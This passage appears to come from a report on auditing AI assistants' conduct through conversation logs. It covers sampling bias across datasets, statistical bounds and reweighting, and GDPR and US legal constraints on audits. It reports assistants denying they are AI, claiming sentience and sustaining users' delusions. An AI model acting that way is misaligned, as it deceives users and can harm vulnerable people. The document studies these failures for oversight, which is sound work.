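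The mix of users also changes over time. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) studied Microsoft's Bing Copilot from April to September 2024, when simple factual lookups fell from 62.4% of tasks to 49.2%. Most of the shift came from new users who behaved differently from the early ones. The roughly 12,000 individual users tracked in the study barely changed their habits. An auditor who compares two periods is therefore partly comparing two groups of people.

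The mix of conversations in a sample also depends on whether the auditor draws conversations or replies. Anthropic used both methods in *Clio*, drawing conversations at random in one and drawing the assistant's replies at random in the other, then keeping the conversation around each reply. The second method favours long conversations because they contain more replies. If a log has a million conversations of one reply each and 10,000 conversations of 100 replies each, long conversations would make up about 1% of a small sample drawn by conversation and about half of one drawn by reply. If assistants misbehave more as conversations get longer, the second method gives a much higher rate of misbehaviour from the same log. Both methods are legitimate, but last year's rate from one can't be compared with this year's rate from the other.

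### Logs that companies share by choice

A developer that voluntarily shows outsiders some of its logs also chooses which ones, and this can lower the measured rate of misbehaviour even if the developer is honest. Its lawyers will hold back conversations connected to a complaint, and its security team will hold back successful jailbreaks, so the remaining conversations show better behaviour than the full set. Anthropic also ran Clio on some API traffic for safety investigations, but restricted the results to authorised staff and published none of them. A developer might also omit conversations to mislead auditors, who can't detect this from the sample alone.

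Sharing can also bias a sample the other way, toward harmful conversations. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) recommends that companies share anonymised records of harmful events, including borderline cases, with independent researchers. Such an archive would be very useful for learning how things go wrong, but any rate of harm calculated from it would be far too high.

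App builders make a similar choice about the traffic from their own products. By default, OpenAI doesn't use API conversations to improve its models. *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs* explains how a business can opt in for all its projects or only some. Some businesses that opt in get free tokens, the word fragments that models process. The most active eligible customers can get up to 1 million a day on larger models and 10 million on smaller ones. OpenAI started the offer in December 2024 and originally planned to end it in February 2025, but it now covers models as recent as GPT-5.6.

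The terms make it fairly clear whose traffic OpenAI will receive. Enterprise and zero-retention customers can't join. Businesses must confirm that they have permission to share the data, and OpenAI asks them not to include anything sensitive, confidential or proprietary, which would be very hard for a clinic or law firm. The free tokens don't cover tool use, so developers have less reason to share traffic from agents that act on websites or files. Anthropic assumed an average of 1,000 tokens per conversation when it estimated Clio's costs. At that rate, a million free tokens a day covers about 1,000 conversations, which gives a student with a side project much more reason to share data than a bank with a customer service line.

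A careful app builder might also switch sharing on for a test project and leave it off for real customers. The shared traffic would then consist of developers' tests. Someone testing a "Sam" persona might type "are you a bot?" twenty times in an afternoon, already knowing the answer. A grader could easily mistake these questions for sincere ones, and if Sam keeps claiming to be human, the measured denial rate would be too high. On the other hand, the traffic would include few of the tenants and patients the rule is meant to protect. It isn't obvious which effect would be larger. The data also goes to OpenAI, so an auditor would need a separate agreement to see it.

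### Public collections of conversations

An auditor who doesn't want to depend on the developer's choices has to get conversations from users, unless there is a court order like the one that produced a sample of ChatGPT logs.

The best-known collection is WildChat. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, collected it through free chatbots on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and datasets. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) notes that visitors needed no OpenAI account, and repeats the guess of WildChat's creators that people who find a chatbot there are more technical than most.

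Hicke and Tomlinson's comparison with Bing Copilot supports that guess. By the end of the period they studied, generating text made up 55.3% of WildChat tasks and 11.6% of Copilot tasks. Even occasional WildChat visitors resembled Copilot's heaviest users. Bulk jobs, such as thousands of translation requests built on one template, inflate the number of conversations later in the collection, so the researchers discarded everything from September 2024 onwards to avoid most of them. They conclude that WildChat "does not represent typical user–AI interactions". Copilot isn't a neutral standard either, since it belongs to a search engine and attracts people looking things up, but the gap is too large for that to explain all of it.

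LMSYS-Chat-1M has about a million conversations with 25 models, from as many as 210,000 IP addresses, according to *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026). Many come from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and say which is better. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) describes these conversations as shorter, with more edge cases and badly defined tasks. People went there to judge the models, so they often typed things they would never need to ask.

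Anthropic ran Clio on both collections and compared them with Claude.ai. Coding was common everywhere, at 15% to 25% of conversations, but the rest differed a lot:

| Collection | What stood out |
|---|---|
| Claude.ai | Web and mobile app development, over 10%; writing, research and education, 6% to 10% each |
| WildChat | A large share of requests to write prompts for Midjourney, an image generator |
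| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Attempts to test what models can and will do, with a large cluster of requests for extreme sexual, hateful and abusive content |

An auditor who measured refusals on LMSYS-Chat-1M would therefore find far more of them than ordinary users encounter. The running audit would have a different problem with this dataset, because a visitor who asks a model whether it is human is probably testing it. On WildChat, someone asking for forty image prompts has no reason to raise the question.

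These collections are still somewhat useful for predicting how models behave. Williams and colleagues repeated their replay experiment with 100,000 WildChat conversations for each of three models. Their forecasts of misconduct in ChatGPT were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used recent ChatGPT traffic. The WildChat forecasts also correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. So an outsider can get a rough estimate without private logs. But the test covered only OpenAI's models, and WildChat's users were already talking to OpenAI's models, so the method may work less well for other companies' models.

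Another source is *ShareChat* (2025), a dataset of conversations that users published themselves through the "share" links many assistants offer. The users didn't know while chatting that researchers would read their conversations, so they had no reason to act differently for an audience. But people choose which chats to share, and they tend to pick those they consider appropriate or valuable. They almost certainly won't share a humiliating failure, though they might share a funny one. ChatGPT accounts for over 70% of the conversations and Claude for less than 1%, so the dataset is nearly useless for auditing Claude.

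### Data donation

In data donation, users export their whole chat history and give it to researchers. Since they wrote the messages before they knew of the study, this also avoids the problem of people behaving differently when observed, and it includes the dull and embarrassing chats along with the good ones, unless the donor deleted them first. Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, paid 300 people to request their ChatGPT data under European data-protection law and hand it over, at $5 for the conversations and a few dollars more for a survey and other files. They compared the result with WildChat:

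| Average | All WildChat users | 300 heavy WildChat users | 300 donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations per user | 1.8 | 418 | 461 |
| Exchanges per conversation | 1.7 | 2.6 | 6.0 |
| Time from start to end of a conversation | 0.2 hours | 0.4 hours | 16.6 hours |
| Days between first and last use | 2.2 | 333 | 714 |

Both studies of WildChat identify users by internet address, which can change, so one busy person may count as several users. This may explain why about 95% of users appear only once in one study, while the other found that WildChat is full of expert users. The donated conversations are far longer, and people return to them for days. An auditor would look for emotional dependence or slow changes in conduct in this kind of extended use, but a collection like WildChat contains little of it. In the donated histories, the rate at which ChatGPT described itself in human terms doubled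 over about three years.

The donors are not typical either. Karnam and colleagues accepted only people with at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days, and 61% of the donors were men. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), Roy Chowdhury and Garimella collected 202,590 conversations from 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, countries that such studies often miss. They recruited through Clickworker, a site that pays people for small online jobs, and so reached people who already work online. People who use AI mainly inside WhatsApp or a search engine aren't in the data. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) used the same donors to audit medical answers, and warns that the donors don't represent their countries' populations.

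To find out how donors differ from other users, researchers need to know something about the people who refused. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) surveyed users of Character.AI, where people chat with invented characters, and 237 of them also donated their chats. Users donated more often if they had used chatbots for longer, confided more in them or were single, and less often if they had higher well-being or used the chatbot more intensively. An estimate of how common emotionally risky conversations are, based on these donors, could be too high because unhappy people are overrepresented, or too low because the heaviest users are underrepresented.

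*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) found almost no such difference. It compared 425 people who donated records of their paid survey work with 342 who didn't, and the two groups used ChatGPT about equally often, roughly one conversation every four days. But everyone in the comparison had already shared a ChatGPT history with researchers, so the result provides little evidence about people who would never donate.

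### What two audits learned from donated chats

Researchers also filter what they receive, and this can change the sample more than the donors did. Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Chatbots Accommodate*, audited companion chatbots, which people use as friends or partners. They started with 553 donated transcripts from Character.AI and Replika, and kept 145 after removing roleplay in which the user was telling a story or playing a fictional character, and chats with little beyond a greeting. The filter kept 47 of the 57 transcripts from Replika and 98 of the 496 from Character.AI, so Character.AI's share of the data fell from 90% to 68%.

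The researchers wanted to know how chatbots respond to sincere distress, so it made sense to remove fiction. The running audit excludes questions to fictional characters for the same reason. But a conversation can start as fiction and become sincere. One user in Moore and colleagues' study began by writing stories with a chatbot and came to believe it was a sentient version of one of the characters. A roleplay filter could remove the first half of that case or all of it.

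Chu and colleagues then estimated how likely each chatbot was to give each kind of reply when a user was vulnerable. When people described distress with no outside cause, such as general hopelessness, Replika mostly asked follow-up questions, while Character.AI had no dominant response. They compared these results with a separate controlled study in which 110 people talked to GPT-4.1 weekly for four weeks. GPT-4.1 was 25 percentage points more likely than Character.AI to give practical advice, and 30 points more likely than Replika. Over the four weeks, its chance of asking a follow-up question about this kind of distress fell by about 8 points a week, and it increasingly set boundaries or referred people elsewhere.

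The result for GPT-4.1 over time is the most reliable of these, because the same people returned each week. The Character.AI result is weak because the donated chats involved 112 characters whose settings the researchers couldn't see, and when they redrew the sample at random, the most likely response to this kind of distress stayed the same only 48% of the time. The researchers treat the gaps between chatbots as differences between datasets, since the users and collection methods also differed.

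Moore and colleagues chose their cases even more narrowly. They studied 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, many of whom they found through a support group. Some of these people had already appeared in the news. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages, and the chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of theirs. The researchers manually confirmed that 69 messages expressed suicidal thoughts.

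None of these percentages measures how often such things happen to ChatGPT's users in general. The researchers excluded logs that showed no sign of delusion, so every log in the study showed at least one. They also relied on people who were willing and able to come forward, which could leave out both the mildest cases and the worst. One of the 19 people had died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

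The logs are much better for seeing how a bad conversation develops. Declarations of romantic interest and claims of sentience were far more common in longer conversations, though this doesn't show which caused which. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) examined how delusional content passes between user and chatbot. It found that the strongest influence sustaining this content was the chatbot's consistency with its own earlier messages, ahead of its tendency to mirror the user's beliefs, which is usually blamed. If that holds more widely, an auditor who samples single replies will miss much of the cause. The running audit, which samples one conversation per account, would have drawn at most 19 of these people's 4,761 conversations.

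### How far missing conversations could move the rate

In the running audit, the corrected rate was 1.12%, or 1.124% with one more digit. Suppose that 30% of all conversations in which someone sincerely asked the question never reached the sample, because of the filters above. The true overall rate is then a weighted average:

overall rate = 0.70 × 1.124% + 0.30 × (rate in the missing conversations)

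Nobody knows the last number, but it has to lie between 0% and 100%. If the assistant never denied being an AI in the missing conversations, the overall rate is 0.79%. If it did so every time, the rate is 30.8%. These limits are often called Manski bounds, after the economist Charles Manski, and they need no assumption about who is missing. They are also too wide to be of much use, so an auditor will usually want to assume something:

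| The missing conversations have | Overall rate |
|---|---|
| No denials | 0.79% |
| The same rate as the sample | 1.12% |
| Twice the rate | 1.5% |
| Five times the rate | 2.5% |
| Ten times the rate | 4.2% |
| Nothing but denials | 30.8% |

If the rate in the missing conversations is at most five times the rate in the sample, the overall rate is at most 2.5%, before accounting for sampling error. Under the same assumption, using the upper end of the audit's 95% interval (1.8%) as the sample rate raises that limit to about 4.0%.

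The assumed factor of five may be too low. Sharma and colleagues found that the potential for harm in Claude's conversations was more than eight times as common on relationships and lifestyle as on software, even within a single company's traffic. A product that tells its assistant to pose as Sam could differ from the consumer app by much more. The auditor can instead calculate how high the rate in the missing cases would have to be to change the verdict. For the overall rate to reach 5%, the assistant would have to deny being an AI in 14% of the missing cases, about 12 times the measured rate. Readers can then decide whether that is plausible.

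The 30% is itself uncertain because a developer can count the conversations it left out but can't tell how many contain the sincere question without grading them. If 30% of all conversations are missing and people ask the question twice as often in those as in the rest, about 46% of the conversations that contain it are missing.

Even a small random sample from the missing part would help more than any of these assumptions. If the developer let the auditor check 300 relevant conversations from app builders' products, and none contained a real denial, then by the rule of three, the rate there would be below about 1%. The overall rate would then be at most about 1.1%, ignoring sampling error in the original 2,000.

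### When reweighting works

Auditors can sometimes correct a lopsided sample by giving more weight to the kinds of conversation that it has too few of. Suppose 200 of the audit's 2,000 conversations were long ones, with a denial rate of 4%, and the other 1,800 had a rate of 0.8%. Together these give the familiar 1.12%. If the developer's records show that long conversations really make up 30% of the relevant traffic, the reweighted rate is:

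0.30 × 4% + 0.70 × 0.8% = 1.76%

The corrected estimate is less precise because it depends heavily on 200 conversations with about eight denials. The 95% interval widens from 0.4%–1.8% to roughly 0.7%–2.8%.

Reweighting works best when the researchers created the imbalance themselves and so know its exact size. Hicke and Tomlinson had two people check a language model's judgements of whether users had completed their tasks, using a sample chosen to include many of the rarer labels. One person agreed with the model on 52% of that sample and the other on 39%. After reweighting to the real mix of labels, the researchers estimated that the two would agree with the model on 72% and 81% of ordinary conversations, respectively.

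Auditors rarely have that advantage. They need to know the true mix of conversations, which usually only the developer can tell them, and the right details about each conversation. *RAW* (2026) points out that nobody can adjust LMSYS-Chat-1M for changes over time or for a few people having many of the conversations, because it has no dates or user identifiers.

Reweighting also assumes that, within each group, the missing conversations resemble the ones in the sample. But a long chat that a user deleted may be very different from one the user kept. *The Rise of AI Companions* tried to correct for this with a Heckman selection model, which estimates each person's chance of donating and uses it to adjust the results. This was possible only because the study had survey answers from people who refused to donate. The method also relies on assumptions about how unmeasured reasons for donating relate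 to what the chats contain, and the data can't fully test these assumptions.

Weighting cannot correct for a group that is missing entirely. Anthropic's published Clio results include no API conversations, so the auditor has none to weight more heavily and can rely only on the bounds.

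## What data-protection law requires before an auditor sees anything

Before a developer runs a grader over a million conversations for an outside auditor, both must work out whether data-protection law allows it. For an assistant with European users, the main law is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which also covers companies elsewhere that offer services to people in the EU (Article 3). Fines for breaking its central rules can reach 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, so developers' lawyers tend to read it cautiously. The GDPR rarely forbids an audit outright, and more often affects whose computers process the conversations and what information may leave them.

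### Whether the log is personal data in the auditor's hands

The GDPR applies to personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable person (Article 4(1)). It doesn't apply to anonymous data, from which nobody could reasonably work out who a person is. If the developer replaces the tenant's account number with a code and keeps the list that links codes to accounts, the data is pseudonymous (Article 4(5)) and is still personal data for the developer. It is harder to say whether it is personal data for an auditor who never gets the list.

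The EU's Court of Justice dealt with this problem in September 2025. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that handles failing banks, had asked former shareholders and creditors of the failed bank Banco Popular Español to comment on whether they should be compensated. It sent some of the pseudonymised comments to the consultancy Deloitte. Several people complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees privacy in the EU's own institutions, that nobody had told them about Deloitte.

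In *EDPS v SRB*, the Court held that pseudonymised data may be personal data for one recipient but not for another, depending on whether the recipient has means reasonably likely to identify the people concerned. A case note in the Global Privacy Law Review, *Case C-413/23 P, EDPS v. SRB*, calls this the "relative" approach. The case concerned a separate regulation for EU institutions, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* notes that the GDPR defines the key terms identically.

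Some lawyers expect the ruling to make data sharing much easier (Skadden, *In a Landmark Decision, EU Court Clarifies When Pseudonymised Data Is Not*, 2025), but it will probably help less with chat logs. A chat may contain a lease, a workplace and the name of an ex-husband, and an auditor with a search engine could often identify the user from these details without any list of codes. The developer also can't argue that a user's messages are only about landlords or medicines and not about the user. The Court of Justice of the EU's press release *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) states that personal opinions are necessarily closely linked to the person who expresses them.

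The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, published draft guidelines on pseudonymisation in January 2025. The draft treated pseudonymised data as personal even when the codes and the key were held by different parties, which is hard to reconcile with the later ruling. The Board was still finalising the guidelines in early 2026, according to IAPP's *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*. Either way, the draft usefully suggests that the developer decide in advance which people must be unable to link the codes to individuals, and then consider everything those people might know.

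A 2014 opinion by the Board's predecessor gives three tests for whether data is anonymous. Nobody should be able to single out a person in the data, link two records about the same person, or infer something about that person. The example audit's main result, 40 flags among 2,000 conversations, easily passes these tests, but a table showing one denial among Icelandic speakers who asked about dementia care might fail them. Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on what results can reveal, can protect such small groups more strictly.

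| What the auditor receives | Is it personal data for the auditor? |
|---|---|
| Full transcripts with account details | Yes |
| Full transcripts with codes instead of names | Usually yes, because the text can identify people |
| One label per conversation, with a random code and no text | Possibly not, if the auditor has no realistic way to decode it |
| Totals for large groups | Normally not |

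Even if the auditor receives only aggregate totals, somebody has to process the conversations to compute the totals. The GDPR applies to that processing wherever it happens, so sending the auditor less data doesn't remove the developer's obligations.

### Who is responsible for the audit

A controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. For a consumer app, the developer is the controller. For the tenant's chat on the property website, the controller is normally the website's owner. The developer is then a processor and may use the conversation only on the owner's documented instructions (Article 28(3)). If the developer gave the conversation to an auditor on its own initiative, it would become a controller for that use (Article 28(10)) and would probably break its contract.

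For API traffic, the law does block the audit unless the app builder agrees, which gives developers a respectable reason to leave that traffic out of their studies. Lawyers disagree about whether a developer could anonymise the app builder's conversations first and share only totals, because anonymising is itself a use of personal data and the builder may never have authorised it. A clause in the standard contract would settle this. The GDPR already gives app builders a right to audit their processors (Article 28(3)(h)), but only on data protection, so they can't use it to find out whether the assistant lies.

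An auditor who decides what to measure is probably a controller, perhaps even without seeing any conversations. In *Wirtschaftsakademie* (2018), the Court of Justice held a German training company that ran a Facebook fan page jointly responsible with Facebook. The company could choose criteria for Facebook's statistics about visitors, but it received only anonymous results. An auditor could instead work as the developer's processor, but would then have to follow the developer's instructions, which is awkward for someone who is supposed to be independent.

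The running audit looks rather similar, since the auditor writes the grading instruction and gets back counts. Joint controllers have to agree on who does what and tell users the essence of the arrangement, and users can exercise their rights against either of them (Article 26). The auditor might therefore receive requests about data it cannot open. If the developer has the final say over the questions, as Anthropic did when it removed one of Oxford's, the auditor could reasonably argue that it is not a joint controller, but it would be conceding some independence.

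### The legitimate-interest test applied to the running audit

Every use of personal data needs one of six legal bases (Article 6(1)). Consent suits a study of volunteers, but it would limit a random sample to people who agreed. A public authority can rely on a task that the law gives it. For a private auditor working with a willing developer, the most plausible basis is legitimate interests (Article 6(1)(f)). It applies only if there is a legitimate interest, the processing is necessary for that interest, and the interests and rights of the people concerned do not override it.

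The first step is easy here because finding out whether an assistant claims to be human is a lawful and specific aim. The EU's AI Act separately requires providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI (Article 50). The developer may also rely on the auditor's interest, since the interest can belong to a third party.

For the second step, the auditor has to show why the sample must be so large. In about one conversation in 500, the user sincerely asks whether they are talking to an AI. With 100,000 conversations instead of a million, the auditor would expect 200 such questions, and the corrected denial rate of 1.12% would have a 95% interval from zero to about 3.3%. The audit couldn't distinguish an assistant that never denies being an AI from one that denies it to one in thirty people who ask.

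The necessity test also applies to each use of the data separately. The developer needs account identifiers to draw one conversation per account, but it can remove them afterwards. The grader has to read the text, but the auditor needs only the labels. Checking the grader is harder to justify because strangers have to read private conversations. If they labelled 5,000 conversations without a denial instead of 500, the result would be much more precise, but they would read another 4,500 conversations. A regulator would probably ask whether made-up conversations, or real ones that users had chosen to share, could serve nearly as well.

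The third step depends heavily on what users would reasonably expect, how sensitive the data is, whether children use the product and what safeguards are in place. Most users probably expect a company to check its product with software, but they are less likely to expect an outsider to read what they wrote about something private, such as a divorce. A grader that runs on the developer's servers and returns only totals should pass this step. Human review of a few thousand de-identified conversations might pass with strong safeguards. Handing over all million transcripts would almost certainly fail, and it would fail the necessity step first because the auditor doesn't need them all.

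Users can object to processing on this basis (Article 21), and the controller must then stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue. People who object are probably not typical users, so excluding their conversations adds a little to the selection bias.

### Reusing conversations for an audit

A company that collects data for one purpose may not reuse it for an incompatible one (Article 5(1)(b)). If the developer's privacy notice already covered checks of the assistant's conduct, the audit may raise no problem. Otherwise, the developer has to compare the old and new purposes, considering the link between them, the context, the kind of data, the consequences for users and the safeguards (Article 6(4)). Checking an assistant's honesty is closely linked to running it, which favors compatibility, but the sensitivity of the conversations weighs against it.

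The GDPR is more generous to scientific research and statistics, which it doesn't treat as incompatible with the original purpose if the controller applies the safeguards in Article 89. These include using as little data as possible, and using anonymous data where that is enough. Universities usually rely on the research part of this rule, but the statistics part may suit an audit better. Recital 162, in the GDPR's explanatory preamble, describes a statistical purpose as one that produces aggregate data, which nobody uses to make decisions about a particular person. A denial rate fits this description well, but the audit would stop fitting it if the developer used the flags to ban accounts or to contact a user who seemed to be in danger.

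It is less clear whether an audit counts as scientific research. Recital 159 favours a broad reading that includes privately funded work. A university group that publishes its methods and results should qualify, but a company that certifies assistants for a fee and keeps its reports confidential probably wouldn't, even if it ran the same code on the same log.

Lawyers also disagree about whether a compatible use needs a separate legal basis. Some take Recital 50 literally and hold that it doesn't. Others take the more cautious view that the controller must still satisfy Article 6. In either case, an auditor that becomes a separate controller should have its own legal basis.

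### Health, politics and other sensitive subjects

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the use of data about health, political opinions, religion, ethnic origin, sex life and a few other subjects unless an exception applies, and legitimate interest is not one of the exceptions. People tell chatbots about all of these subjects unprompted, so Article 9 is the provision most likely to stop an audit that otherwise looks lawful.

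The Court of Justice has read the prohibition on processing sensitive data broadly. In a 2022 Lithuanian case, it held that the published name of someone's spouse or partner could count as sensitive data because it may indirectly reveal sexual orientation. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), it held that when a company collects mixed data as a block and can't separate it, one sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition. A log of a million conversations certainly contains at least one sensitive item.

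Explicit consent is an exception, and it works for people who donate their chats. For a random sample, the most promising exception covers research and statistics (Article 9(2)(j)), but it requires a basis in EU or national law. In Germany, Section 27 of the Federal Data Protection Act provides that basis. It allows the use of sensitive data for research or statistics without consent, where this is necessary and the controller's interests substantially outweigh the individual's. Rules elsewhere differ, so the same audit might be lawful in one EU country but not another. Data about criminal convictions and offences has its own restrictions (Article 10), which could matter for an audit of how an assistant responds to people planning or confessing crimes.

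A deeper disagreement is whether Article 9 applies whenever sensitive data is present or only when a company sets out to learn something sensitive. Under the narrower reading, a grader that looks only for "are you human?" would have no Article 9 problem, even if the user mentioned a diagnosis two messages earlier. The *Meta* ruling favours the broader reading. If that reading is right, developers may already have trouble justifying their ordinary logs, and an auditor can't be in a stronger legal position than the company that collected the data.

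Filtering out sensitive conversations would only partly solve the problem. Software has to read a conversation to classify it, and some audits, such as those of how an assistant handles suicidal users, need the conversations that the filter would remove.

### People the user mentions, and what everyone must be told

People mentioned in a conversation, such as a user's ex-husband, have data-protection rights too. The GDPR probably doesn't apply to the user who typed his name, because it exempts purely personal or household activities (Article 2(2)(c)), but the developer can't rely on that exemption. The user also can't consent on his behalf, so an auditor who has permission from every user still needs another legal basis for processing data about the people those users mention.

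When a company collects data directly from users, it has to tell them its purposes, its legal basis and the recipients or categories of recipient (Article 13). In *EDPS v SRB*, the Court held that this duty belongs to the relationship between the person and the controller, so it applies before any transfer and whether or not the recipient could identify anyone. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) applies the same reasoning to OpenAI's contractors. The developer in the running audit could therefore break the law by not giving its users this information, even if it sent the auditor only random codes and labels that count as anonymous in the auditor's hands.

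A general category such as "independent auditors" can be enough for the privacy notice, but a user who makes an access request is normally entitled to the recipients' names, as the Court decided in 2023 in a case about the Austrian postal service. If the audit is a new purpose, the developer must tell users before it starts (Article 13(3)).

Article 14 covers data that a controller got from someone other than the person concerned. It applies to the ex-husband and, for an outside auditor, to the users as well. Controllers don't have to contact people individually when that would take disproportionate effort, particularly for research or statistics, but they must take protective measures such as publishing the information. This exception seems sensible, because a letter telling the ex-husband that he appears in a chat about a divorce would do far more damage than the audit.

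### Impact assessments and auditors outside the EU

Under Article 35 of the GDPR, a controller must assess the impact on people before it starts high-risk processing. The article lists large-scale use of sensitive data as an example, so a million-conversation audit needs an assessment. The assessment must describe the processing, show that it is necessary and proportionate, set out the risks and explain the safeguards. The auditor's sample-size calculation is useful evidence of necessity and proportionality.

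If a high risk remains despite the safeguards, the controller has to consult the regulator first (Article 36). The regulator has up to eight weeks to respond and can take six more for complex cases. Ordinary API requests to Anthropic expire after 30 days, so many of the relevant records could be gone before the regulator responds. The GDPR allows longer storage for research and statistics (Article 5(1)(e)), but the developer would have to plan for this and explain it, because keeping conversations that would otherwise be deleted also affects users.

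Sending personal data outside the EU needs further justification (Articles 44 to 50). An auditor in California who opens a file on a server in Dublin counts as receiving a transfer, even without downloading anything. American organisations can certify under the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, but only if the Federal Trade Commission or the Department of Transportation has jurisdiction over them. This generally excludes many nonprofits and universities, which are among the most likely auditors. They would usually sign the EU's standard contractual clauses instead and assess whether American law undermines the protections in those clauses.

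None of this is necessary if only anonymous totals leave the EU. The rules are less clear for coded labels that the auditor can't decode. Kennedys' *What a key CJEU data ruling means for cross-border transfers* interprets *EDPS v SRB* to mean that whether data is personal depends on whether the recipient can identify people. But the developer can still identify them, and the Court assessed the duty to inform from the position of the party sharing the data, which here is the developer, so a cautious lawyer would still use the standard clauses.

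### The rights behind data donation

An auditor can avoid many of these obstacles by getting conversations from users, who have a right to a copy of their personal data (Article 15), normally free and within a month. If the company processes the data by automated means on the basis of consent or a contract, a separate right to portability (Article 20) lets users get a machine-readable copy of the data they provided and, where technically feasible, have the company send it directly to someone else.

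The difference between the two rights matters for an audit of the assistant's conduct because users clearly provided their own messages, but it is debatable whether they provided the assistant's replies. The right of access is broader and probably covers most replies, since they respond to the user's situation. The histories that Karnam and colleagues collected under European law included ChatGPT's replies. Other people's rights limit both rights, so a donor's consent doesn't settle what researchers may do with the ex-husband's details.

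Under current law, users don't have to explain why they want their data. In *FT v DW* (2023), a patient who suspected a dentist of making mistakes asked for the medical records, apparently to prepare a claim. The Court of Justice held that the dentist had to provide a first copy for free, even though the patient's purpose was unrelated to data protection. By the same reasoning, users should be able to request their data in order to donate it to an auditor. The European Commission has since proposed a change that could weaken this right.

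### Where the Digital Omnibus stands in December 2026

The Commission presented the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws, on 19 November 2025. Its changes to the GDPR are not yet law. The member states' governments agreed their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). The final negotiations can begin only once the European Parliament has a position, which it expects in February 2027. That is too late for the agreement EU leaders had called for by the end of 2026.

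Parliament is divided. In June, its civil-liberties and industry committees published a joint draft that largely preserves the GDPR's safeguards on individuals' rights, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break* notes that the draft left some issues open because the political groups disagreed. The camps were still far apart in October, according to Ströbele Romero's *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026). Parliament approved a separate Digital Omnibus on AI on 16 June 2026 (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026), but that law amends the AI Act and does not settle these GDPR questions.

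Several of the proposed changes would affect log audits. The last column below comes from a June draft, the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026).

| Subject | GDPR now | Commission's proposal | Council draft, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data that the holder can't link to a person | Depends on case law | Not personal data for that holder | Definition unchanged, with a new article on pseudonymisation |
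| Scientific research | Not defined in the articles | Broad definition that includes support for innovation | Must be autonomous and independent, with verifiable and transparent results |
| Notice when reusing users' data for research | Required | Not required if impossible or disproportionately difficult | Same exemption, but only for reuse by the same controller |
| Access requests | Motive generally irrelevant | Company may refuse if the person abuses the right for purposes other than data protection | Company may refuse if it can demonstrate an abusive intention |
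| Sensitive data left over in AI systems and their datasets | No special exception | Limited exception | Same, but not for data that users supply to a deployed system |

The new definition of personal data has caused the most argument. The Board and the EDPS opposed it, and the governments dropped it. White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, quotes the EDPS, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, as saying it "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data". Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, complains that the governments' version leaves too much to regulators whose strict readings made reform necessary. The June draft would have the Board issue an opinion on when pseudonymisation works. Under that draft, if an auditor passes coded records to someone who can decode them, the records can become personal data for both the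 auditor and the recipient.

The research definition may matter more for the running audit. An auditor whose findings the developer can veto might not count as autonomous and independent, and would then lose the research exemptions. The exception for leftover sensitive data would help little in either version, because the Commission designed it for data that companies had tried to avoid collecting, and the June draft expressly excludes what users tell a deployed assistant. The Commission's recital on legitimate interests would help somewhat more, since it gives accurate and safe AI outputs as an example of an aim that may benefit society.

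The proposed limit on access requests is the clearest threat to data donation. Under the Commission's wording, a developer might refuse a request because its purpose is to help an auditor rather than to protect the donor's data. The June draft would make such refusals much harder, since donors rarely intend any abuse. People have often used access requests for purposes other than data protection. *Digitaler Omnibus*, a page on the German news site netzpolitik.org, gives the example of Uber drivers who used them to defend their rights as workers. It also reports a European Trade Union Institute study that concludes the proposal would weaken employees' data rights. In November 2026, a coalition of civil-society groups, unions, researchers and companies urged lawmakers not to sacrifice such protections for simplification (LDH, *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs*,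 2026).

### American law and developers' own promises

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR. The closest federal obstacle to sharing a log is the Stored Communications Act of 1986. It bars companies that offer communication or remote-computing services to the public from disclosing the contents of users' messages, unless they have lawful consent or another exception applies. Congress wrote it with email and outsourced data processing in mind, and lawyers disagree about how it applies to chatbots.

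Because a message to a chatbot goes to the developer's own system, the developer can argue that it is the intended recipient, whose consent is enough for disclosure. The Act's protection for remote computing also applies only if the provider has no right to access the contents for purposes other than storage or processing, so a user who lets the developer train on chats may have weaker protection than one who refuses. If the Act does apply, it bars the developer from sharing transcripts without consent, but not from releasing totals. It also allows a company to share records other than message contents, such as times and model versions, more freely with a private auditor than with an American government agency.

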